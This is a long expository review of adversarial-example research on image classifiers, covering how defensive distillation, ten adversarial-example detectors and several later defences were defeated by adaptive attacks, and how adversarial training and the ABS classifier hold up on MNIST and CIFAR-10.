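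The defence's inventors had seen the same effect but took it as a sign that the network had become smoother. They found gradients with a mean size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at T = 100, but for only eight images without distillation. However, multiplying all the logits by 100 would also flatten the probabilities around most images, without moving the boundary between two digits.

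An attacker who knows about the defence can undo the effect by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. The division doesn't change the predicted label, because the largest logit stays the largest. Carlini and Wagner noted that Szegedy and colleagues' search would work again with this correction, or with the logit-based margin loss.

JSMA exists in two versions. Its inventors originally used the gradients of the logits, but they told Carlini and Wagner in correspondence that they had switched to the gradients of the probabilities when attacking their distilled networks. The probability version fails because its gradients vanish, and the logit version also fails even though its gradients do not vanish.

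Carlini and Wagner traced this second failure to the way JSMA chooses pixels. It looks for pixels that raise the target's logit and lower the sum of the other nine logits. Suppose changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely digit's by 15, from −100 to −85. The change would bring the target closer to being the predicted class, and the least likely digit would still be far from it. But the sum of the other logits would rise, so JSMA rejects the pixel. Carlini and Wagner argued that distillation makes this fault worse by enlarging the logits.

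Larger logits can be only part of the answer. If every logit became 100 times larger, both quantities that JSMA compares would grow by the same factor for every pixel, so JSMA would choose the same pixels as before. Distillation must also change the sizes of the logits relative to one another.

The fast gradient sign method initially fails against defensive distillation because the gradients are zero. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T to fix this, but the attack still failed, and they acknowledged that they could not explain why.

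Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, later offered a different account of which attacks fail. They looked at the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit, which is

pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the digit named in the loss and 0 for the others. An untargeted attack names the correct digit. On a distilled network that digit's probability is almost exactly 1, so the gradient is 1 − 1 = 0. A targeted attack names a wrong digit whose probability is almost 0, so the gradient is 0 − 1 = −1, which is as strong as it can be.

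Katzir and Elovici tested defensive distillation at T = 30 on a network that distinguished only two MNIST digits. The untargeted fast gradient sign method failed, but the equally simple targeted version succeeded. They concluded that Carlini and Wagner's attack had beaten the defence because it was targeted, not because it was sophisticated.

This seems to contradict Carlini and Wagner's finding that Szegedy and colleagues' search, which is also targeted, fails on distilled networks. The implementation may explain the difference. If a program first computes the target's probability and rounds it to zero, the logarithm in the loss is undefined and the gradient is lost. Computing the loss from the logits in one step preserves the gradient of −1.

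Katzir and Elovici's distinction also holds only for cross-entropy, since an untargeted attack with the margin loss has no vanishing gradient either. And their account doesn't solve the puzzle of the fast gradient sign method, because dividing the logits by T should restore the gradient for both kinds of attack.

Another of their experiments suggests that the softer labels, the original reason for using distillation, contributed very little to the defence. They trained a single network at a high temperature on the ordinary labels, without a teacher, and then set T to 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it matched the full procedure in accuracy and in resistance to attack.

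### The first break

The defence fell before the L2 attack appeared. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, described a modified JSMA that made three changes. It divided the logits by T and took the gradients of the resulting probabilities, it used a simpler rule for scoring pixels, and it picked one pixel at a time instead of two. The new score was

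2 · (gradient of the target's probability) − (sum of the gradients of all ten probabilities)

The ten probabilities always add up to 1, so the second term is zero. The attack therefore just picks the pixel that most increases the target's probability.

On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack produced the chosen wrong digit in 96.4% of cases and changed 36.4 pixels on average, which Carlini and Wagner gave as 4.7% of the image. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of cases and changed 45 pixels. They warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had tuned their changes to the attack for distilled networks. Even so, a small repair to the attack that distillation's inventors had used raised its success rate from under 1% to over 96%.

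JSMA had never been an optimal attack, so a defence might stop it for superficial reasons. Carlini and Wagner therefore advised designers to find out why an attack fails before concluding that a defence works.

### Distances on distilled networks

The three attacks in Carlini and Wagner's main paper succeeded on every image against networks distilled at T = 100. The table compares their mean distances for a randomly chosen wrong label.

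| Dataset | Distance | Undefended | Distilled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0 | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner wrote that distillation had added "almost no value". They described the L0 and L2 attacks as slightly worse than on undefended networks and the L∞ attack as about equal. That is a fair description of the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about four-fifths. For the easiest wrong label, the CIFAR-10 L2 distance more than doubled, from 0.17 to 0.36. (The corresponding L∞ figure appears to fall, from 0.0092 to 0.002, but this is probably a misprint. An average of half a grey level would be possible only if about half the images had needed no change.)

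The phrase is easier to defend as a claim about security. A distance of 0.60 on CIFAR-10 is a root-mean-square change of under three grey levels, and the attack always succeeded. Papernot and colleagues had reported that distillation blocked about 95% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and more than 99% on MNIST.

The increase on MNIST may also be smaller than 25%. Chen and colleagues obtained an average distance of 1.97 on Carlini and Wagner's own undefended model, and 2.2 is about 12% above that. Two separately trained networks can easily differ by that much.

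Carlini and Wagner's temperature experiment tested more directly whether the defence worked as its inventors believed. They trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each one. JSMA's success rate fell steeply as the temperature rose, as in the original paper. But the mean distance to the adversarial examples found by the L2 attack had a correlation of −0.05 with temperature, which is practically zero. If higher temperatures made a network more robust, that distance should have increased.

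The result doesn't rule out a small benefit that is the same at every temperature, perhaps from training on softer labels. It also covers only MNIST, so it can't explain the larger increases on CIFAR-10.

An attack that uses no gradients provides an independent check, since vanishing gradients can't affect it. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the label a network gives each image. It starts from random noise that the network mislabels and moves towards the original image in small random steps, keeping only steps that leave the image mislabelled. They ran it on networks of Carlini and Wagner's design, using the same distillation code.

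Their scores are median squared distances per pixel value, which convert to the following L2 distances:

| Dataset | Undefended | Distilled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.68 | 1.81 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 52% |

Brendel and colleagues called the changes needed for distilled and undistilled networks fairly similar and concluded that distillation did not significantly increase robustness. The CIFAR-10 score in their table more than doubles, though squaring makes the increase look even larger. Both attacks needed slightly larger changes for the distilled network on MNIST and substantially larger ones on CIFAR-10, although each comparison involves only one distilled network per dataset.

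*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) goes further and states that distillation does make networks more resilient. It introduces CLEVER, a score meant to measure robustness without relying on any particular attack, and distilled networks scored higher than ordinary ones. But the paper reports that the iterative gradient sign method, a much simpler attack than Carlini and Wagner's, reached a 100% success rate on distilled networks once it had enough steps (500 on MNIST and 250 on CIFAR-10). Distillation may therefore move the nearest adversarial examples somewhat farther away, but it does not come close to removing them.

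### A second test by transfer

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and gave them to the distilled one.

A minimal-distortion example is poorly suited to this, because it lies just across the first network's boundary and another network's boundary may be slightly farther away. The two-pixel classifier shows the problem. The first network's lead for the original class is g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.6. Suppose a second network has a lead of

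g′(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.1

With κ = 0, the attack on the first network ends at (0.36, 0.38). There g′ is still 0.5, so the second network gives the correct label. With κ = 1, the attack goes on to (0.24, 0.22), where g′ is −0.5 and the second network is also wrong.

Suppose distillation multiplies the second network's logits by 100. The lead at (0.24, 0.22) changes from −0.5 to −50 but stays negative. The test depends only on where the boundary lies, and the attacker never has to compute a gradient on this network, so it doesn't matter whether the gradient rounds to zero.

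Carlini and Wagner first measured transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily as they raised κ from 0 to 20, levelling off at nearly 100%. They then replaced the second network with one distilled at T = 100. The examples still transferred, but κ had to reach 40 before all of them did.

A larger κ also means a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner gave the success rates for each κ but not the distances, so the experiment doesn't show how visible the examples at κ = 40 were. It also doesn't explain why distillation doubled the required κ. The distilled network's boundary may be somewhat farther from the images, which would fit the modest increase in the direct test.

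Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers of any new defence attack it directly and also show that high-confidence adversarial examples made on an ordinary network do not transfer to it. A defence that fails this transfer test is vulnerable, but one that passes may still have adversarial examples that do not fool ordinary networks.

### The inventors' response

The defence's inventors accepted that it could be beaten, and their own group produced some of the evidence. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and others attacked MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, using a substitute network trained only on the target's labels. The fast gradient sign method failed when applied directly to the distilled networks, but adversarial examples made on the substitute succeeded at every temperature.

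They called the underlying problem gradient masking. They explained that distillation reduces the gradients close to the training images, while the undistilled substitute still has the gradients an attacker needs. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) generalised this. An attacker can use transfer to get around any defence that only obstructs the search for adversarial examples and leaves the network's mistakes in place.

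Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, conceded that their defence "can now be evaded", citing both the substitute attack and Carlini and Wagner's. They proposed a revised version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. It runs the first network on each training image about 20 times, switching off units at random, and measures how much the logits vary. The second network has an eleventh class for outliers, and the more the logits varied for an image, the more of that image's label goes to this class. The network can then reject suspicious images, so the defence is partly a detector, and detectors need to be tested with attacks designed for them.

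In Papernot and McDaniel's MNIST tests, the revised network labelled 97.28% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. Against the fast gradient method and JSMA, it recovered the correct digit or flagged the input as an outlier for a large share of the examples with an L2 distance below 4. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded when κ was between 2 and 2.5. Beyond a distance of about 5, Papernot and McDaniel saw the digits begin to change, with parts of the original erased or the wrong digit faintly visible.

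Adversarial examples made on other networks fooled the revised network about as often as those made on it directly. Papernot and McDaniel took this as a sign that the revised network was less likely to be masking its gradients, but they called their evaluation preliminary.

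## Attacks adapted to a defence: ten detectors of adversarial examples

Defensive distillation was meant to make a network label altered images correctly. After it and similar defences failed, many researchers tried adding a detector to recognise and reject altered images, which looked easier than labelling them correctly. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose this approach. They got past all ten, mostly with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

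### Three attackers

How well a detector works depends on what the attacker knows about it, so Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers:

- **Unaware:** the attacker makes adversarial examples for the undefended classifier and does not know that a detector will check them.
- **Full knowledge:** the attacker has all the weights of both the classifier and the detector.
- **Partial knowledge:** the attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither its weights nor its exact training data. This attacker trains a similar system on other data, attacks that, and relies on transfer.

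All three used the L2 attack from 2016 with a chosen wrong label. Its mean distance on an undefended MNIST network was 2.05, the baseline for the MNIST results below.

A detector can also reject ordinary images, so its detection rate means little by itself. One detector in the study had to reject 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner asked designers to report how many adversarial examples a detector catches when it wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary images.

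### One objective for the classifier and the detector

An attacker with full knowledge has to make the classifier give the wrong label and the detector accept the image. The 2016 attack handles only one objective, so Carlini and Wagner combined the two conditions by treating "adversarial" as an eleventh class beside the ten digits. Suppose a separate detector gives each image a score D(x), which is positive if it considers the image adversarial. The logit for the eleventh class is then

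(D(x) + 1) × (highest digit logit)

If the highest digit logit is 8 and D(x) is 0.5, the eleventh logit is 12 and the combined classifier outputs "adversarial". If D(x) falls to −0.25, the eleventh logit is 6 and the combined classifier outputs the digit. This works as long as the highest digit logit is positive. The attacker can now run the unmodified L2 attack on the eleven logits. When the target digit has the highest logit of the eleven, the original classifier mislabels the input as that digit and the detector doesn't flag it.

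Carlini and Wagner chose this formula over others that express the same two conditions because it is mostly linear, so a single value of the constant c can work throughout the search.

### An extra class for adversarial examples

Kathrin Grosse's group added an eleventh class, for adversarial examples, to the classifier itself. They trained an ordinary network, made an adversarial example from each training image, and trained a second network on both the original images and the adversarial examples.

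This worked very well against an attacker unaware of the defence. After Carlini and Wagner trained it on examples from the L2 attack, it caught 98.5% of new ones on MNIST and labelled half of the rest with the correct digit. An attacker who knew all about it could still fool it every time, and the mean distance from the original images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, or 10%. The second network had learned to recognise adversarial examples made for the first, but it had adversarial examples of its own that were almost as close.

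### A detector that relied on MNIST's empty borders

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns called components. The first components account for most of the variation between images, and the later ones account for almost none. They found that adversarial examples had unusually large weights on the later components.

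Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and then looked for the cause. The last 74 of the 784 principal components accounted for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance and consisted almost entirely of border pixels. These components therefore reveal the grey that an attack not designed to evade the detector adds to MNIST's black borders. Using the same analysis on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between ordinary and adversarial pictures.

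The detector therefore relied on a peculiarity of how the makers of MNIST framed their digits. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples that changed only the early components, and the detector missed them.

### Density in the last hidden layer

Reuben Feinman's group compared images by the output of the network's last hidden layer, h(x). If the network labels an image t, the detector measures how close h(x) lies to the outputs for training images of class t:

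KDE(x) = average over those images s of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would give the most distant images the most weight.) This method is called kernel density estimation. The detector rejects an image if its density is too low.

On MNIST this caught the L2 attack's examples when the attacker was unaware of it. For the attacker with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to the usual objective:

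‖δ‖² + c · ( f(x + δ) + max(−log KDE(x + δ) − ε, 0) )

Carlini and Wagner set ε so that the new penalty was zero only when the altered image had a higher density than half of the training images. The attack first found an ordinary adversarial example and then changed it until the detector accepted it, so c could differ between the two stages. To save time, the attack at first estimated the density from only 100 random training images.

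This attack also succeeded, but its mean distance was 3.81, 86% above the baseline, which the authors judged enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 the detector was useless even against an attacker unaware of it, because the adversarial example had a higher density than the original picture 80% of the time.

### Disagreement between random networks

The same group's other detector used dropout, which switches off some of a network's units at random. It runs an image through the network about 30 times, with different units off each time, and measures how much the probabilities vary. The designers hoped that an ordinary digit would keep its label in every run while an adversarial example would not. If F is the list of probabilities from one run, the uncertainty is

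U(x) = (average of ‖F‖²) − ‖average of F‖²

and the detector rejects the image if U(x) exceeds 0.02. Suppose 29 of the 30 runs are certain that the image is a 7 and one is certain that it is a 1. Then U(x) = 1 − (29² + 1²)/30², or about 0.064, so a single dissenting run is enough for rejection.

The detector caught 96% of adversarial digits produced by the fast gradient sign method and JSMA while rejecting fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. It caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker used the L2 attack without knowing about the detector.

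Carlini and Wagner first attacked the detector with the eleventh-class method, using U(x) − 0.02 as its score. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. They traced the failure to the scaling problem seen with cross-entropy in 2016. U(x) depends on probabilities instead of logits, so no single c works well.

Carlini and Wagner then removed the uncertainty term U(x) from the objective. They fixed a number of random dropout patterns and minimised the sum of the margin losses for the resulting networks. If all of these networks label the image t, a network with a new random pattern very probably will too, so the uncertainty will be low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time on MNIST, at a mean distance of 3.68. A researcher who had stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the detector resisted an attacker with full knowledge.

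Carlini and Wagner called 3.68 the largest distortion that any of the defences required, but their own figure for kernel density estimation was 3.81. Dropout was still the better defence overall, because it also raised the mean distance on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1. They considered it the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, although they judged the changes to the CIFAR-10 images entirely imperceptible.

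### The other six detectors

| Detector | Unaware attacker | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network that examines the image | Caught 98% on MNIST | Mean distance 2.31 on MNIST |
| Separate network that examines the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10 but rejected 28% of ordinary pictures | Mean distance on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Classifier that uses only the first principal components | No separate test | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
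| Principal components of the inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST but rejected 37% of ordinary digits | No test needed |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | Found no difference with 100 MNIST images or 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | No test needed |
| Blurring the image before classifying it | Corrected 80% of the adversarial digits | No increase in distance |

The third detector shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its classifier was a simple network without convolutional layers. Restricting it to 25 components made it nearly three times as robust as the same network with all 784, but an undefended convolutional network was more accurate and more robust than either. Carlini and Wagner found no benefit from applying the same restriction to a convolutional network.

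Blurring failed because averaging each pixel with its neighbours is another convolutional layer, which the attacker can include in the network before running the L2 attack as usual.

### What the distances add to the success rates

The L2 attack has no distance limit, so with a suitable objective it should succeed against any classifier. The mean distance therefore separates useful detectors from worthless ones better than the success rate, which can be near 100% for both. On MNIST, blurring did not increase the mean distance, while the extra class increased it by 10%, dropout by 80% and kernel density estimation by 86%. In an early version of the paper, Carlini and Wagner recommended comparing defences by the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example, which they argued was a better single figure than the success rate at an arbitrary limit.

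The 3.68 for dropout is still only an upper bound, and a better objective might lower it.

The study also gives good reason not to rely on MNIST alone, because MNIST results can overstate or understate how well a defence works on colour images. Kernel density estimation had the largest effect of any detector on MNIST but none on CIFAR-10, and the principal-component detector worked only because of the black borders in MNIST images. Dropout, however, increased the distortion an attack needed by a larger proportion on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner explained that attacking randomly varying networks is nearly as hard as making examples that transfer, which takes about four times the usual distortion on CIFAR-10.

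### Gradient masking as a general problem

Other defences besides distillation also depended on gradient masking. A year after the detector study, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed that they withstood attackers with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients. Adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker.

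Athalye and colleagues found three causes. Some defences include a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others change the image or the network at random, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The rest process the image through so many repeated steps that the gradient almost vanishes or becomes enormous.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can still use the rounded image to compute the original class's lead, but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. In the two-pixel classifier from earlier sections, the lead is g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.6 and the image starts at (0.6, 0.7), so the gradient is (3, 4) as before. Moving against this gradient changes the label at a distance of about 0.42, compared with 0.40 without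 the defence. At that point the pixels (0.348, 0.364) round to (0.3, 0.4), and the lead is −0.1. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. It works if the substitute used for the gradient is close enough to the step it replaces.

They used BPDA against thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A model that combined this encoding with adversarial training appeared to be 80% accurate on CIFAR-10 under L∞ changes of up to 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

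Against randomised defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws at each step. The 2017 attack on dropout used much the same idea. One defence for ImageNet resized and padded each picture at random, and its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging reduced the defence's accuracy to zero, compared with 32.8% under the designers' own strongest attack.

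Defense-GAN, which its designers tested on MNIST, was the one defence that attacks broke only partly. It trains a network, called a generator, to produce images of digits, and replaces each input with the closest image the generator can make. The designers had tried the L2 attack without a distance limit, and it fooled the strongest version of the defence less than 5% of the time. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign that the attack was failing, since with no limit it should always succeed.

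The first attack searched for adversarial examples among the generator's images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. It found one for every digit, at 1.46 times the mean distance for an undefended network. But the real defence finds the closest generated image only approximately, and this shifted the examples enough that they no longer fooled the classifier. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time at L2 distances of up to about 4.

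Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

- A single gradient step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the gradients works better than one that has them.
- An attack with no distance limit still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient descent missed.
- A larger distance limit does not make the attack succeed more often.

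Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own tests. Adversarial examples transferred from another network lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' attack with full access to the model left it at 80%.

As the 2018 paper warned, a defence with none of these signs may still be masking its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers nevertheless came to treat the list as sufficient proof that a defence does not mask its gradients.

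### Thirteen more defences

By 2020, nearly every new defence came with some adaptive attack by its designers, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the results.

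The table gives the accuracy of six of the defences on CIFAR-10 under L∞ changes of up to about 0.031 (0.01 for the third).

| Defence | Designers' result | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the largest outputs of each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Several networks combined as an error-correcting code | 57% | Under 5% |
| Several networks trained to differ from one another | 48.4% | 0% |
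| Deleting random pixels and reconstructing them, with adversarial training | About 50% | 32% |
| Mixing the input with other images | About 57% | 43.9% |
| A separate adversarially trained detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

Many of the original tests had failed for ordinary reasons. The designers had run PGD for only ten steps against the networks trained to differ from one another. Tripling the step size lowered the accuracy from 48% to 26%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating PGD and then adding the boundary-following attack of Brendel and colleagues lowered it to zero. The error-correcting code defence computed logarithms of numbers it had just obtained from exponentials, which made its gradients numerically unstable, much as had happened with distillation.

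One defence used a Fourier transform to resist L0 changes on MNIST. Its designers claimed an accuracy of over 75% when an attacker could change 55 pixels, although people had already seen a different digit after about 25 pixels were changed. The designers had attacked only the network without the transform. When Tramèr and colleagues ran the 2016 L0 attack on the whole system, it needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, so they considered the defence no better than an undefended network.

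Another detector exploited a weakness of minimal-distortion attacks by adding random noise to an image and checking how much the logits changed. Examples from an attack such as Carlini and Wagner's lie almost on the boundary between two classes, so a little noise often changes their label. PGD's examples lie well past the boundary, but the network is abnormally confident about them, which the detector also catches. Tramèr and colleagues searched for a small change that gave the altered image the same logits as an ordinary image from another class. The detector had supposedly caught 71.4% of attacks, but it caught only 17% of these, or 10% in a more elaborate version. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

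Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their thirteen successes don't mean that every published defence would fail. The fourth and sixth defences in the table kept some robustness under attack, though less than the researchers expected from standard adversarial training.

They also argued that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack, the best automatic tool at the time, had covered four of the same defences. It only partially succeeded against two of them, while their own attacks broke both completely.

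### Whether an attacker would know so much

Designers of defences can fairly object that a real attacker would rarely know every weight of both the classifier and the detector. Chuan Guo's group, which proposed random transformations of the input, considered the attacker's ignorance of the random choices "particularly crucial". Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, such as the weights, but think a convincing test should at least give the attacker the network's design, the training method and the ability to submit images.

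The tests with partial knowledge address this objection directly. The table compares them with the tests with full knowledge on MNIST.

| Detector | Mean L2 distance, full knowledge | Mean L2 distance, partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 5.1 |
| Extra class | 2.26 | 5.3 |
| Kernel density estimation | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | 3.68 | 4.23 |

With partial knowledge, the attack succeeded 98% of the time in the first, second and fourth rows. For the extra-class detector, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker one half of the training data and the defender the other, and each trained a network. The detector increased the distance the attacker needed by only 4%. For kernel density estimation, the attacker knew the classifier but had only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used. The attack worked just as well. Even without changes, the examples from the full-knowledge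 attack on dropout fooled a separately trained network 90% of the time.

Hiding the network's weights did make the attack harder, however. It raised the mean distance for an undefended network from 2.05 to 5.1, well past the 3.81 at which people supposedly begin to notice. Hiding the weights therefore protected the digits far more than the extra class did, and it requires no detector. These attackers also knew what kind of detector they faced, and one who knew nothing about the extra class would usually have been caught.

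Other designers argue that their detector is hard to attack because of how it works. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) proposes a detector that looks for adversarial changes with statistics designed to find messages hidden in images. It points out that attacks on neural-network detectors cannot be applied directly to this one, because it does not use a neural network. But an attacker may not need the detector's gradients. Athalye and colleagues tested a detector that compares an image with its nearest neighbours in the network's inner layers, a step that gradient descent handles badly. Its designers had not intended it as a defence. Athalye's team ignored the detector and made high-confidence adversarial examples for the CIFAR-10 classifier, changing each colour value by at most 0.015. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared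 with 98% of unaltered pictures.

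## Digit classifiers that resist, and how robustness claims are checked today

Most of the defences that Carlini, Wagner and others attacked between 2016 and 2018 added little or no robustness. The main exception was adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered images that keep their original labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues gave this method its usual form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). On their MNIST network, newer attacks found adversarial examples much closer to the original images than Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack had.

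### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues instead minimised the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within a budget ε:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image and y its label. The inner maximum is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimum is training. If the maximum loss for an image is small enough, no change within the budget can make the classifier mislabel it, whatever method the attacker uses.

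The two-pixel classifier from earlier gives the original class a lead of g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.6, which is 2 at (0.6, 0.7). With an L∞ budget of 0.3, the worst change darkens both pixels by 0.3 and lowers the lead by 0.3 × (3 + 4) = 2.1, so the classifier fails. Training would then adjust the numbers in g. Replacing −2.6 with −2.3 would leave a lead of 0.2 after the same attack, but it would also reduce the lead for every image of the other class by 0.3.

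Deep networks have no such formula for the worst change, so Mądry's group approximated it with PGD. On MNIST they set ε to 0.3. For each batch of images, PGD started from a random point within that budget and took 40 steps of 0.01 per pixel. They then updated the weights as in ordinary training, but on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the network is smooth and the maximum is exact, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the worst perturbation is then also the gradient of the inner maximum. Neither condition holds here, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

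Robustness depended on both the attack used in training and the size of the network. Networks trained on the fast gradient sign method learned to handle its narrow range of examples but had no resistance to PGD. Very small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn to classify ordinary digits.

The full-sized adversarially trained network labelled 98.8% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with 99.2% for the same design after ordinary training. The fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.3, reduced the ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 6.4%. The table shows the adversarially trained network's accuracy at the same budget.

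| Attack | Starting points per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD with the margin loss, 40 steps | 1 | 94.0% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

Later attacks hardly changed the result. Schott and colleagues cite one that lowered the accuracy to 88.79%, and their own combination of attacks left it at 88%. These results, together with the proven 4.2-fold gain on a much smaller network, are good evidence that adversarial training really moves adversarial examples farther away, at least in L∞ distance.

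### The same network under other distances

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD with an L2 budget and reported that their network kept "quite good accuracy" even at an L2 distance of 4.5, where the changes were large enough to confuse a person. Schott's group reached a very different conclusion with a wider range of attacks. For each image, they kept the smallest distance that any attack found. They recorded a distance of 0 if the network already misclassified the original image, and an infinite distance for a failed attack. The table gives the median distance, followed by the accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.5, an L∞ distance of 0.3 or 12 changed pixels.

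| Network | L2 | L∞ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.1; 8% | 0.08; 0% | 9 pixels; 19% |
| Undefended, pixels first turned black or white | 0.9; 3% | 0.34; 64% | 11 pixels; 38% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 1.4; 35% | 0.34; 88% | 4 pixels; 0% |
| ABS | 2.3; 80% | 0.23; 8% | 22 pixels; 78% |
| Binary ABS | 1.3; 39% | 0.44; 77% | 36 pixels; 82% |

Adversarial training multiplied the median L∞ distance by about four but raised the median L2 distance only from 1.1 to 1.4. Under L0, the adversarially trained network did worse than the undefended one. The L0 attack adds random black and white pixels until the label changes, then restores them one at a time as long as the label stays wrong. Changing four pixels was enough for half the images.

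The pixel counts alone would have shown that the claim about L2 was false. If an attacker changes four pixels by at most 1 each, the L2 distance is at most √4 = 2. At least half the images therefore have an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 2, so the network's true accuracy at 4.5 cannot exceed 50%. Schott's group did not test L1, but the median L1 distance cannot exceed 4, because four changes of at most 1 add up to at most 4. By comparison, an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows changes that add up to 235 across the image.

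MNIST images contain almost no grey, which explains much of this. Turning each pixel black or white before classification gave an otherwise undefended network the same median L∞ distance to an adversarial example as adversarial training did, but it does not protect against changing a pixel by more than half its range. An L2 distance of 1.4 is enough to change eight pixels by 0.5 each.

### A classifier that models each digit

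Schott and colleagues designed ABS, or analysis by synthesis, without aiming at any one distance. It contains ten generators, one for each digit, and each has learned to turn a short list of numbers into an image of its digit. To classify an image, ABS does the following:

1. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random lists and keeps the one that gives the best match.
2. It improves that list with 50 steps of gradient descent.
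3. It scores each digit by how close its generated image is to the input and how typical the list is, then picks the highest score.

The scores depend on L2 distances, so they can only change gradually. Suppose the best generated "7" is at a distance of 4 from the input and the best generated "1" is at 6, and ignore how typical the lists are. An attacker who moves the image by r can bring it no closer than 6 − r to any generated "1", while the best "7" is at most 4 + r away. The label therefore can't change until r reaches 1. With the full formula, the researchers calculated an average lower bound of 0.69 on the distance needed to change ABS's label. This bound isn't proven, because it assumes the search always finds the closest image a generator can make.

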